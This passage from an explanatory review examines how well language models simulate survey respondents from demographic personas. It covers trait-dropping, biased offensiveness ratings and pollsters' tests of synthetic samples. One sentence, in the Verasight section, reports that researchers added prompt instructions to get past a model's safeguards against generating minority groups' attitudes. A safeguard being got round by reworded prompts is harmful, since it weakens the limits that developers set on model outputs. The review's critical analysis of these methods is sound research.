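The similarity score is 1 when two errors point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Here the error for Black Republicans looks almost exactly like the error for Black people in general, and less like the sum of the errors for Black people and for Republicans, as if the prompt had never mentioned the party.

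For every pair of traits on every question, Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested whether the sum of the two traits' errors fitted better than the closer-fitting of the two errors alone. They made about 336,000 of these comparisons for GPT-4o-mini, and the single error fitted better in 78.4% of them. For the other seven models, that share ranged from 75.3% to 81.2%.

### What a 78% win rate means

That percentage is hard to interpret on its own. The comparison favours the single errors because there are two of them and only the better one counts. In half of the comparisons, the two similarities also differed by 0.023 or less, so a little random variation in the model's answers could change the result.

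The researchers therefore measured what the contest would report if they knew the truth. They built artificial errors for pairs of traits by adding GPT-4o-mini's real single-trait errors together, and mixed in noise from the repeated runs. The single error still won 40.3% of these contests, although the sum was the right answer every time. They then built artificial errors from one trait only, again with noise, and the single error won 84.3%. The observed rate belongs on a scale between these endpoints:

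index = (78.4 − 40.3) / (84.3 − 40.3) = 38.1 / 44.0 = 0.87

An index of 0 means the model combines both traits fully, and 1 means it uses only one. A value of 0.87 could come from a model that ignores one trait completely in most cases or from a model that nearly always weights one trait much more than the other, and the contest does not show which.

There is a complication, which Rennard and Xypolopoulos treat as a robustness check. The models are already wrong about the average American, by nearly as much as they are wrong about a typical pair. This general error is part of every single-trait error, so adding two of them counts it twice. The sum then points in the wrong direction even for a model that combines traits perfectly. Subtracting the general error once solves the problem:

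predicted error for A and B = error for A + error for B − general error

With the corrected sum, the single error won 73.6% of GPT-4o-mini's contests, and the endpoints moved to 35.5% and 83.1%. The index falls from 0.87 to 38.1 / 47.6 = 0.80, which is still far closer to dropping a trait than to combining two.

The table gives the uncorrected results, with endpoints that use each model's own noise.

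| Model | Single error wins, two traits | Index | Full sum wins, three traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.1% | 0.90 | 8.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 77.8% | 0.83 | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o | 77.6% | 0.86 | not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.9% | 0.85 | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.4% | 0.86 | 7.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 81.2% | 0.90 | 8.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 75.3% | 0.84 | 9.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | 0.95 | 10.0% |

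The last column covers profiles with three traits. The sum of all three single-trait errors predicted the profile's error better than any single error or the error for any pair at most 10% of the time. GPT-4o-mini scored 7.8%, close to the 6.6% expected if it never combined traits and far from the 67.2% expected if it combined them perfectly. The error for a pair was the best predictor in 52% to 66% of cases, depending on the model, and a single error was best in most of the rest. A three-trait persona therefore behaves like one with at most two traits, and perhaps fewer, since pairs mostly behave like a single trait.

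### Real groups do add up

The tracer argument works only if real opinions are roughly additive. If Black Republicans held views that the separate figures for Black people and Republicans didn't predict, a model could combine both traits and still have an error very different from the sum of its errors for each. Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested this by making the same comparison on the survey data. Real respondents have no simulation error, so they compared shifts, meaning how a group's answers differ from the population's.

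In 236,752 comparisons with at least 100 people in the combined group, the sum of the two single-trait shifts predicted the combined group's shift more accurately than the better single shift 44.4% of the time. A perfectly additive population would score only 49.3% with samples of that size, because sampling noise often makes a single shift look more accurate. On the same comparisons, GPT-4o-mini scored 9.3%, while a perfectly additive model with its level of noise would score 29.7%. This is the fairest comparison in the study because it applies the same test to people and the model.

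The researchers also estimated how much weight each trait carries in a combined group. For real people, the median weight was 0.95 for each trait, close to the 1 that perfect addition would give. For the models, the two weights typically added up to 0.98, which the researchers describe as a budget of one identity. The total alone is weak evidence for this because it comes from the models' errors, not their shifts, and a large general error would pull it towards 1 even in a model that combined traits perfectly. The uneven split is more convincing, with one trait typically carrying 88% of the weight. The total also stayed at about 1 when the two single-trait errors had little in common, although a model that combined traits should then score well above 1.

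Additive groups still become more distinctive with each added trait. After the researchers removed sampling noise, the average squared distance from the population was 0.0082 for one trait, 0.0147 for two and 0.0204 for three. That is a 2.5-fold increase, or about 1.6-fold in unsquared distance. Adding three equally strong shifts in unrelated directions would triple the squared distance, so the observed increase is not far from what simple addition would produce.

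None of this rules out a large interaction for one group on one question. If the difference that Kim and colleagues reported between Black women and Black men on climate change is real, it would not show up in an average of 236,752 comparisons.

### The traits that go missing

For each pair of traits, Rennard and Xypolopoulos checked whether the trait that survived in the simulation was also the one that moves real opinion further. It was in 53% to 58% of cases, depending on the model, compared with the 50% to 52% expected by chance.

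The losses varied by trait. Across the five models tested on all the surveys with up to three traits, race survived 9.5 percentage points less often than the human data justified and religion 5.0 points less often, while gender survived 12.5 points more often. Race survived too rarely on all 15 topics, including the survey wave about racial issues, where the shortfall was 11.4 points. Two open models already had the same deficit before their developers trained them to follow instructions.

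Within race and religion, GPT-4o-mini mainly lost the minority identities:

| Identity | How often it survives, compared with human data (points) |
|---|---|
| Jewish | −23.0 |
| Hispanic | −22.3 |
| Atheist | −20.7 |
| Mixed race | −19.3 |
| Black | −19.0 |
| Asian | −19.0 |
| Roman Catholic | +3.9 |
| Protestant | +6.4 |
| White | +16.3 |

A simulated Black woman is therefore too likely to answer like a simulated woman of no particular race. When a profile combined party and race, the simulated shift looked more like the party shift 73% of the time, so a simulated Black Republican's answers probably reflect party more than race. The problem is not clearly smaller in newer models. On the two waves that allowed a comparison, the shortfall for race was 7.3 points in the older models, 6.2 in GPT-5.5 and 8.0 in Claude Sonnet 5.

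### Asking the model to use both traits

Telling the model to take both identities into account did not help. With GPT-4o-mini, the single error won 79.4% of contests on the test wave with the normal prompt, 79.5% with the instruction and 79.0% when the model reasoned step by step before answering. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate rose from 79.7% with the normal prompt to 83.1% with the instruction and 85.5% with step-by-step reasoning.

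Reversing the order of the traits also made little difference. The same trait survived in 76% of cases for Gemma-2-9B and 88% for Claude Haiku 4.5, so a model does not simply use whichever trait comes first. Role-playing one respondent at a time and reading option probabilities also gave single-error win rates between 75% and 84%. These checks cover fewer models than the main experiment, and the tests of trait order used a single wave.

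### The noise floor and rare personas

Rennard and Xypolopoulos split each real group of at least 40 people into random halves and measured the distance between them to find out how much of the error comes from the survey itself. Both halves represent the same population, so any difference is sampling noise.

| Traits in the profile | Distance between halves of the same real group | GPT-4o-mini's error |
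|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.079 | 0.212 |
| 2 | 0.120 | 0.238 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.269 |

The model's error rises by 0.057 from one trait to three, but the sampling noise rises by 0.068, because groups with more traits have fewer people. Adding traits therefore made the estimates neither clearly better nor clearly worse. Comparing two halves of a group also overstates the noise, because each half has only half the respondents and both samples are noisy. Measured against the full group, a perfect simulator's error would be about half the figures in the middle column.

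Sampling noise also inflates the measured error for unusual combinations of identities. Republican atheists and Black Republicans had the highest raw errors, which fits the common expectation that models struggle with people who defy a stereotype, but they are also the smallest groups. For Republican atheists, the researchers attribute 0.099 of the 0.277 raw error to sampling noise. The remaining 0.178 is below the average for typical profiles. Across all profiles, the corrected error was very slightly higher for common combinations than for rare ones.

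This casts doubt on, but does not refute, the finding by Shor and colleagues that models do substantially worse on less common groups. Errors and noise partly cancel, so subtracting the full expected noise removes too much, especially from the smallest groups. Rennard and Xypolopoulos avoided this problem by repeating the test on groups of at least 100 people, and again found no larger errors for rarer groups. But a typical wave includes only about thirty Black Republicans, too few for that test. The safest reading is that nobody has shown an extra error for such personas after removing noise, but a moderate one could still exist undetected.

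### Adding up the real figures

The researchers then asked how accurate addition would be if the single-trait figures were right. They took the real distributions from the survey and calculated

estimate for A and B = distribution for A + distribution for B − population distribution

with any negative shares set to zero and the rest rescaled. This is the same sum that gave 74% for Black women in the invented example near the start. Its average error was 0.062, compared with 0.238 for GPT-4o-mini's own simulation of the pairs. That is about what a perfect simulator would score. When they put GPT-4o-mini's single-trait estimates into the same formula, the error was 0.247, slightly worse than the simulation.

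Nearly all of the error comes from wrong single-trait estimates. Even if GPT-4o-mini accurately combined its estimates for Black people and for Republicans, it would be combining two bad estimates. Dropping a trait adds little error by comparison, because a single trait typically moves real opinion by only 0.04 to 0.09. This added error will matter more as single-trait estimates improve. GPT-5.5's errors were 34% to 38% smaller than GPT-4o-mini's on the same questions, yet it dropped traits just as often. Even when the average added error is small, it falls mostly on questions where the dropped trait matters, and that trait is too often a minority race or religion.

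The result also means that pollsters with solid survey figures for Black respondents and for Republicans can cheaply produce a decent estimate for Black Republicans by addition, without a language model. Multilevel regression uses the same regularity more carefully. The 0.062 figure slightly understates the error, because the Black Republicans in the survey also count towards both of the larger groups. When the researchers estimated the single-trait figures from one half of the respondents and tested them on the other half, the error was 0.106, still below the 0.134 of noise in samples of that size. But the method only works for questions already included in a survey, and silicon sampling is most appealing where no survey exists.

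### How far the result reaches

All the results above concern Americans answering multiple-choice questions in English between 2017 and 2021. The prompts did not mention a year, so some of the measured error could be real change in opinion since then. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 answered only two of the 15 waves, one about local crime and personal worries and one about science. The personas were bare lists of traits, and longer life stories or interviews might produce different results.

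Memorisation could also produce this effect, because single-trait tables from these surveys are public and a model that recalled the closest one would appear to drop a trait. The effect should then be strongest where the model's single-trait estimates are most accurate, but Rennard and Xypolopoulos found no such pattern. The single error won 78% to 79% of contests whether those estimates were good or bad.

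*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) simulated 685 respondents from each of 30 countries in the European Social Survey on 42 questions, mainly with a small version of Qwen 2.5. It added groups of traits to the prompt one at a time. With only age and gender, the simulated country averages were unrelated to the real ones (a median correlation of −0.03). Adding the country's name raised the correlation to 0.52, and the country's name without age or gender did equally well. A full profile of 20 variables reached only 0.44.

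A country's name is, unsurprisingly, the best predictor of that country's average, so the results within countries are more informative. In the main tests, the median correlation between simulated and real individuals was at most 0.028, while an ordinary regression on five demographic traits reached 0.210. On 22 of the questions, labeling the ends of the answer scale in words raised the median from 0.010 to 0.079, still well below the regression. The traits carried information about people's opinions that the model made little use of. Wang did not score combined groups such as young Polish women, so the study supports the general pattern but not the finding about which traits disappear.

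*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated groups with up to four traits on political opinions, moral dilemmas and the appeal of websites. It took pairs of groups that disagree strongly in real life and checked whether the simulated groups disagreed too. The correlation between real and simulated disagreement was at best 0.30 and sometimes negative, down to −0.37 for GPT-4o on websites. These figures probably understate the true relationship somewhat, because picking the pairs with the largest observed disagreement tends to favour small groups with noisy answers, and no model can reproduce that noise.

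*Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) compared a full profile of eight traits with no profile at all, without testing the steps in between. It used two small models and American answers to the World Values Survey. The profiles did not clearly improve the results overall, and the distortions they introduced fell disproportionately on underrepresented groups. Because the traits were added all at once, the comparison cannot show which of them caused the distortions.

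### Rating texts as a member of a group

Companies and researchers also use language models to rate texts in place of human annotators, for example to flag offensive comments. People's backgrounds explain some of their disagreement about what is offensive, so users may ask the model to rate texts as a member of a particular group would. *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (2023) reported that adding words such as "Black" and "man" to the prompt did not consistently improve predictions of those groups' ratings.

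*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested 23 open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The models rated tweets for intimacy, Reddit comments for offensiveness and workplace emails for politeness, all on five-point scales. Each prompt included either no profile or one or two traits from gender, age, race and education. The researchers compared the models' ratings with 43,402 ratings by 971 people with known demographic traits.

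They read off the probabilities of the five options and compared them with the ratings of the matching group. Their distance counts how many steps along the scale the average answer would have to move, and they turned it into a similarity score:

similarity = 1 − (average steps moved / 4)

The main result is how much adding a profile to the prompt changes this score. A negative change means the model matched a group, such as Black annotators, less well when told to rate as a member of that group.

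In models tuned to follow instructions, the kind most people use, profiles helped some groups and hurt others. Averaged over the three tasks, they helped slightly for White people, men, college graduates and people with a high-school education or less. They hurt for Black people (−0.033), Asian people, women and people with graduate degrees. With two traits, the change was +0.009 for White men, −0.019 for Black men and −0.036 for Black women. Occhipinti and colleagues summarise this as helping majority groups and hurting minorities, which fits the results for race better than those for education. In the untuned versions of the same models, profiles helped every group.

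Most of the loss of accuracy came from offensiveness ratings, where the change was −0.074 for Black annotators and −0.087 for Black women, the largest in the study. The change for Black women equals 0.35 steps (0.087 × 4), as if 35 of every 100 ratings had moved one step further from those Black women gave. No minority profile reduced accuracy on politeness.

The losses held up better than the gains under a different prompt. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) had shown that the wording of a persona prompt can change the results considerably. When the researchers repeated the experiment with an interview-style prompt from that paper, the average change in the tuned models was negative for all 16 single-trait groups, including White people and men.

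### A correct shift from the wrong starting point

The average ratings help explain the losses. The table shows how far each group's offensiveness ratings differed from the average annotator's, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how far the profile shifted the tuned models' ratings. The last column is the sum of the models' shifts for race alone and gender alone.

| Profile | Real difference | Models' shift | Race shift + gender shift |
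|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.061 | +0.104 | +0.119 |
| Black men | +0.061 | +0.063 | +0.076 |
| Asian women | −0.010 | +0.043 | +0.049 |
| Asian men | +0.016 | +0.001 | +0.006 |
| White women | −0.019 | +0.005 | +0.013 |
| White men | −0.008 | −0.025 | −0.030 |

For Black women, the models overshot by about 70%. Much of this error comes from gender. Women as a whole rated the comments almost the same as the average annotator (+0.003), but the word "woman" raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Occhipinti and colleagues interpret this increase as reflecting a stereotype that women take offence more easily.

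For Black men, the shift in offensiveness ratings was almost exactly right, yet the match with their ratings got worse. The tuned models generally lost accuracy when their offensiveness ratings went up, which suggests that the ratings were too high to begin with, so even a correct increase would move them further away. For politeness, the models started far too low, at 0.38 against a human average of 0.58, so almost any increase improved the match, although only 5 of the 11 profiles the researchers examined moved the ratings in the group's real direction. A change in similarity therefore does not by itself show whether a model has adjusted its ratings correctly for a group.

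The human figures also rest on few ratings. Each text had about six in total, and many of the Black and Asian groups had a single annotator per text. The researchers excluded Hispanic annotators because there were too few of them, so the study provides no evidence about young Hispanic men.

### Do the models really drop a trait?

In the table above, the models' shifts for combined profiles are close to the sums in the last column. For Black women, the shift is 0.104, which is larger than for either trait alone. The models seem to be using both traits, which is the opposite of what Rennard and Xypolopoulos found.

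Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, report a similar result for a different task. They had 13 open models fill in questionnaires about 10,000 invented Indian personas with six traits each, then tested 738 pairs of identities to see whether the combined effect differed from the sum of the separate effects. On average, it did in only 3.0% of pairs. They also criticise a common audit rule that counts a result as intersectional if a combined group fares worse than each of its identities alone, because two biases that only add together already meet that condition. By this reasoning, the larger loss for Black women in the offensiveness ratings (−0.087, against −0.074 for Black people and −0.035 for women) is not evidence that the combination has an effect beyond that sum.

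Neither result is conclusive. Rahul and colleagues set a strict threshold to avoid false alarms across 738 tests, so they could have missed weaker departures from addition. They also had no real respondents to compare with. The offensiveness figures are averages over many comments and several models. They could look additive even if a single trait decided each rating, as long as it was usually the trait that raised that rating more. Running the tracer contest on individual comments would show whether this happens.

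## Tests by polling organisations

Rennard and Xypolopoulos gave their models lists of only one to three traits. Firms that sell synthetic polls use richer profiles and say these make the results more accurate. StatSocial's *How Accurate Are AI Surveys?*, for example, attributes the accuracy of the company's simulated panel to basing each respondent on real, observed behaviour. Pollsters and academics have tested such claims by running whole synthetic surveys alongside human ones.

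Before the 2026 midterm elections, Michael Dimock of the Pew Research Center warned that more polls were appearing with no human respondents. Bessette Pitney Text's *Why Polling Is Difficult This year* (2026) excerpts his article.

### Pew's digital twins

Pew published its own test, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, on 30 September 2026. Smith and five colleagues tested digital twins, simulated respondents that each draw on one real person's detailed record. They concluded that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the large errors for Republicans, who are one of the largest groups in any national survey.

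In the chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), Smith and colleagues also report that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. If 97% of a simulated sample gives one answer, two equal halves of it, such as men and women, can differ by at most 6 points (94% and 100%), so the exaggerated differences must come mostly from other questions. A client using such a poll could see false consensus on some questions and false divisions on others.

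The result for Republicans agrees with earlier work. In a question-and-answer page from May 2026, the Pew Research Center wrote that previous studies had found AI represents Republican views less well than Democratic ones. Pew runs such experiments to learn from them, not to report opinion. Detailed personal records evidently did not remove the gap between the parties.

These results don't show how accurate the twins are for Black Republicans. In a hypothetical example, the twins make Black adults 10 points too liberal and Republicans 12 points too conservative on one question. If the errors add up, Black Republicans come out 2 points too conservative. If the model ignores race, as Rennard and Xypolopoulos's models often did, the error is the full 12 points. A good record of a Black Republican's past answers could also avoid the problem, because it may contain views that neither label would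 predict.

### Verasight's first tests

Verasight published six reports on synthetic samples between August 2025 and November 2026. The company sells human surveys, but its reports include many of the prompts it used, as well as results that favour synthetic samples.

In the first test, Morris found that simulated answers about Donald Trump missed the real percentages by an average of 4 points in the best model and 23 in the worst. The best model's average error was 8 points for racial and age groups, and its error on Black respondents' disapproval of Trump was about twice that.

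The largest error was about 30 points. The statistics blog FlowingData reports that it was for Pacific Islanders, who make up around half a percent of Americans. A sample of 1,500 would therefore include perhaps seven or eight of them. Even a sample of ten has a margin of error of ±31 points, so the 30-point error is not evidence that the model is worse for Pacific Islanders than for anyone else.

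Verasight summarised this test less carefully in later reports than in the original. In *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* (2026), Morris and Leff give the average subgroup error as 10 points instead of 8. A June 2026 report puts the average error at roughly 15 points for both Hispanic and Black respondents, but in the original, the model's estimate of Hispanic disapproval of Trump was off by only 4 points (62% against 66%).

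Morris also asked about a proposal to limit local zoning rules so that developers could build more homes. The proposal was unlikely to have appeared in the model's training data. Among real respondents, 28% supported it, 43% preferred the existing rules and 29% did not know. Among simulated respondents, 59% supported it, 41% preferred the existing rules and none answered "don't know". The missing "don't know" answers explain only part of the error, because 59% is still 20 points above the 39% support among real respondents who gave an opinion.

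### More information, newer models

Verasight next tried adding information about each person. In *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research* (2025), Morris, Leff and Enns added real voting records, each person's opinion of Trump's tariffs and an instruction to reason step by step, and switched to GPT-5. They compared four set-ups on three questions, and a different set-up was most accurate on each. The set-up that came within a point of the real figures on voting intentions for Congress was the least accurate on Trump's approval. On immigration, the error with all the added information was 11.3 points. A client who tuned a system on a past election would therefore have little reason to trust it on immigration.

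Morris and Leff covered a wider range of topics by inviting other researchers to submit questions. They asked 2,000 adults these questions in December 2025 and used GPT-5.2 to simulate the same people's answers. Across 52 questions with 305 answer options in total, the average error per option was 14.5 percentage points. Errors were smallest on politics (12.1) and largest on health care (23.4).

An average per option makes the failure look smaller than it was, because these questions had about six options each and the average option attracts only 17% of respondents. Total variation distance is easier to interpret, and it follows from the published figures:

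½ × 305 × 14.5 / 52 ≈ 42.5

On a typical question, more than 40 of every 100 simulated respondents would have to change their answers to match the real distribution.

The errors were largest on questions about personal experience. The model's estimate was off by 30 points on whether people had received inadequate medical care, but by 2.5 points on restricting Black Lives Matter protests. Officials are more likely to need estimates of personal experience, since opinions on issues like the protests are easy to find in existing polls. The researchers also had to add instructions to get past the model's safeguards against generating attitudes for minority groups, so a supplier's results for those groups could depend on how it handles the safeguards as well as on the model's training.

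In *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, Ratto (2026) compared three leading models' answers with ten large surveys from the United States and Canada. The models erased real group differences in access to services and other lived experience, but exaggerated some differences by education, sex and race. Overall, their answers for each group were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average. The models did worse for people with less education, lower incomes or no job, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

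Any buyer should ask for that comparison with the average. Real groups often hold opinions close to those of the whole population, so a supplier can report a small subgroup error without having learned anything about the subgroups.

### A synthetic poll built from census records

For its most ambitious test, Verasight tried to build the best synthetic poll it could. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, describe a system called THESEUS, which works in five steps:

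1. It draws 1,000 adult citizens from anonymised census records, with their real age, sex, race, education, income and location.
2. It adds facts about their local area, such as its racial make-up and its vote in 2020.
3. It predicts each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their own finances and main news source, using about 15,000 earlier Verasight interviews.
4. GPT-5.4 reads the profile and estimates how likely the person is to choose each answer to 16 questions.
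5. Weighting brings the sample into line with the population, including the combination of race and party.

Verasight calls these simulated people digital twins, but each one combines one real person's demographics with political views from a statistical prediction.

On the two most familiar questions, THESEUS was off by 2.1 points for Trump's approval and 1.8 points for voting intentions for Congress, close to the error expected from a second poll of 1,000 people. Over all 16 questions, its average error was 6.6 points. The errors per option are again hard to compare because the questions have between three and six options, so the last column converts them to total variation distance (half the error times the number of options).

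| Question | Options | Error per option | Share who would have to change answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote for Congress | 3 | 1.8 points | 3% |
| Trump approval | 3 | 2.1 points | 3% |
| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 3 | 9.2 points | 14% |
| Higher taxes on companies and high earners | 6 | 6.1 points | 18% |
| Awareness of the US strike in Venezuela | 5 | 12.8 points | 32% |

Verasight ranks the error on deportation as worse than the error on taxes, but by this measure the error on taxes is worse. The average over all 16 questions is about 14%, far below the 42.5% in the earlier test, although most of these questions were political and so easier for a model.

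Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Adding a briefing on current news mostly made the estimates worse, because the simulated people's answers all moved towards the national picture in the briefing. Having the model reason step by step helped most, cutting the error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points.

### Why party came out worst

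Subgroup errors were larger than the topline error, and the party errors were the largest, at 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. THESEUS pulled each party towards an even split. This is surprising because party groups are large, so noise explains little of it, and because GPT-4o-mini exaggerated party differences in Rennard and Xypolopoulos's experiments. Morris and colleagues also call it paradoxical that the system did not make the same error for other fairly uniform groups, such as Black voters.

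The third step offers a likely explanation. Verasight predicted party, ideology and vote with separate statistical models, each using only demographics and location. In a demographic group that splits evenly between the parties, 95% of Democrats might have voted for Kamala Harris in 2024. But if the system draws party and vote separately, about half of the simulated Democrats in that group will have voted for Trump. The language model then receives many contradictory profiles and gives middling answers. Race, age and education come from a single census record, so they stay consistent with one another.

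This is a milder form of the flaw in the method of Sun and colleagues, who drew every trait separately. Copying all five political answers from one similar interviewee would have preserved a real person's combination of answers. Morris and colleagues tried this kind of matching and found it generally less accurate, but they describe grading the predicted traits by national totals, which cannot reveal mismatched combinations.

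They also estimate that predicting the traits causes about 3.6 of the 6.6 points of error, and attribute the remaining 3.0 to the language model. But the 3.6 is the average error on the predicted traits, not on the 16 survey questions, so subtracting it from 6.6 doesn't separate the two causes. Running the same 16 questions on people whose party and vote Verasight had recorded would be more informative.

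The 15,000 interviews behind the system would cost around $65,000 to $70,000 on Verasight's panel, so a buyer would be paying for extensive human polling before simulating any responses.

### Fourteen Senate races

A model's training data may include the results of old surveys and elections, so a good score on them can be partly memorisation. In November 2026, Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reported a test whose results the model could not have memorised. The company simulated 1,000 voters in each of 14 states using a version of OpenAI's GPT-6, and froze the forecasts five weeks before the vote.

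| | Synthetic forecast | Polling average, same day |
|---|---|---|
| Typical miss on the margin (root mean square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The error in the first row is the square root of the average squared miss, which gives large misses extra weight. It is measured on the gap between two candidates, so an error of 8.3 points means roughly 4 points on each candidate's share.

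Much of the synthetic forecast's disadvantage was a uniform lean. The squared typical miss is the squared lean plus the squared variation from race to race, so the variation follows:

synthetic: √(8.3² − 5.7²) ≈ 6.0

polls: √(6.4² − 3.8²) ≈ 5.2

Without the lean, the two methods are fairly close, and 14 races are too few to separate them with confidence. The human polls erred in the same direction, and *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) found the same pattern in that year's polling generally. Verasight had calibrated its simulated electorate to the 2024 result, which may have kept the forecast too close to an election that Republicans had won. Forecasters cannot remove such a lean in advance because its size is known only after the votes are counted.

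Verasight also compared its simulation's subgroup results with the CNN Voter Poll, a large voter survey. The simulation mostly got the direction of group differences right (a correlation of 0.79) but made them too small, whereas Pew's twins tended to make them too large. The simulation's errors were largest among young voters, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. These are often the people a campaign most wants to learn about, because it can guess the views of committed partisans without a poll.

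### The Columbia studies

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), a group based mainly at Columbia Business School, tested digital twins in the strict sense, each built from one person's own answers. Their paper, *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, used a panel of over 2,000 Americans who had each spent about two and a half hours answering 500 questions on their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. GPT-4.1 received each person's full record, about 128,000 characters, and answered new questions as that person. The researchers ran 19 studies with 164 outcomes, all registered in advance, on topics from hiring algorithms to luxury goods.

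They defined accuracy as

1 − (average distance between the twin's answer and the person's / width of the scale)

The twins scored 0.748, but random answers scored 0.629, and personas with only 14 demographic facts did about as well as the full twins. The measure also gives high scores to guesses near the middle of a scale. If real answers were spread evenly along the scale, a model that always picked the midpoint would score 0.75.

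The long records did help distinguish individuals. The twins' answers correlated with those of their human counterparts at about 0.2 on average, higher than for the demographic personas. An ordinary machine-learning model needed real answers to each new question from around 180 participants to match this, and its correlation was still below 0.29 with 650. The twins therefore have an advantage when a researcher has no answers yet.

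The records did not improve estimates of the average answer, which is what a poll is usually for. The twins' average was typically 0.352 standard deviations from the human one. The average of n randomly chosen people has a squared error of 1/n in the same units, so the twins match a sample of

n = 1 / 0.352² ≈ 8 people.

Peng and colleagues round this to ten. A client who wants the average could learn about as much by surveying ten randomly chosen people.

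The twins did worse than usual on political outcomes. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Some of these differences may arise because the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, which raises measured accuracy for anyone who chooses middling answers, and because the twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly, as better-educated people are more likely to do. The results for race are in a supplement to the main article.

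### Evidence in favour

The best-known favourable result comes from Joon Sung Park and colleagues, who interviewed over 1,000 Americans for two hours each and gave a model the transcripts to create a "twin" of each person. The twins predicted participants' answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers when asked again.

Ratios of this kind should be compared with the score for random answers. People in the Columbia panel matched their own earlier answers with an accuracy of 0.817, though on a different set of tasks. Dividing the Columbia twins' accuracy of 0.748 by that figure gives 92%, but random answers would get 77%. Park's team measured accuracy differently, so these numbers do not apply to their study. In a 2025 review of that study, Morris and colleagues accept that the interviews improved answers to the General Social Survey,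 but note no significant gain on personality questions or economic games.

Sellers report much smaller errors than Verasight does. StatSocial's *The proof behind the panel* gives an average error of 3.3 points over more than 40 studies, compared with 5 to 6 points for typical online panels that anyone can join. The company checks its twins against published figures from Pew, Gallup and Nielsen, which may have been in a language model's training data. Verasight's best results were also on questions that pollsters have asked many times, so the two companies' findings differ less than they appear to.

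StatSocial also reports coming within 0.7 points of each candidate's share of the 2024 presidential vote. It estimated 49.2% for Trump and 49.1% for Harris, who received 49.9% and 48.4%. Guessing 49% for each would have missed by 0.75 points on average, so this result is weak evidence of skill.

The same document offers clients access to "the audiences traditional research can't reach". If surveys cannot reach an audience, there is no published benchmark for checking estimates of its opinions, and an average error from 40 other studies cannot show how accurate those estimates are.

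### Results for one identity at a time

Almost all of this evidence concerns groups defined by a single trait. Pew singles out Republicans and Black adults, and Verasight's Senate test singles out young people, independents and non-voters. The THESEUS tables split people by race, age, education or party, but never by two at once. Morris and Leff published no subgroup results for their 52 questions. The Columbia plots show accuracy for one trait at a time, averaged over all the others, so a failure specific to low-income Black women would have only a small effect on any one plot.

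THESEUS weights its simulated electorate by race and party, which ensures that it contains the right share of Black Republicans. Verasight has not shown whether their simulated opinions are accurate, but it may have the data to check. About 12% of American adults are Black and roughly half of those are women, so Verasight's 15,000 interviews should include about 900 Black women. On questions asked in every survey, their margin of error would be about 3 points, or 5 with a design effect of 2. Perhaps 270 of them would be aged 18 to 34, with a margin of 6 to 8 points. These margins are small enough to detect errors as large as those THESEUS made for Democrats and Republicans.

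## Explanations of the errors: theory and evidence from inside the models

A survey with enough Black women in it can show that a model is wrong about their opinions, but not why. The cause matters because a gap in the training text needs a different remedy from a fault that developers introduce later, when they turn the raw model into an assistant. Researchers have suggested that models learn about groups mostly from what outsiders write, that training narrows the range of answers, that models fall back on party stereotypes, and that they repeat survey tables they have memorised.

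### Text by a group and text about it

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, offer an explanation based on the training data. Text scraped from the web rarely states who wrote it. A Black woman who posts about her rent seldom mentions her race or gender, so nothing connects her opinion to the label "Black woman". Where that label appears, the writer may well be an outsider describing Black women. A persona prompt uses the label, so the model may reproduce the outsider's description.

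They tested this in 2023 with 3,200 American participants, 16 identities and four models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models). Participants wrote free-text answers, either as themselves or while imitating a member of another group, such as a White person answering as a Black person. The researchers then checked whether each model's answers were closer to the group members' own answers or to the imitations. They used six measures of similarity, two of which compared the opinions expressed instead of the wording. With four models, this gave 24 comparisons per question.

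On a question about what it is like to belong to the group in America today, the models were significantly closer to the imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On two political questions, they were closer to the imitations in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people, 27 for people with impaired vision, 27 for Generation Z and 26 for women, but only 15 for White people. The six measures score the same texts, so these counts are weaker evidence than the same number of separate experiments. One GPT-4 answer about immigration, written as a person with impaired vision, mentions "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border".

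Replacing a label such as "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre usually brought the models' answers for Black men and women closer to what members of those groups wrote. It did less for White men and women. This fits the argument, because authors' names appear beside their text far more often than their race does.

When models were asked to explain whether a message was toxic, their answers were no closer to outsiders' imitations of group members than to the members' own answers. Learning from outsiders is therefore a poor explanation for the errors that Occhipinti and colleagues found in offensiveness ratings.

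### Does training favour the typical answer?

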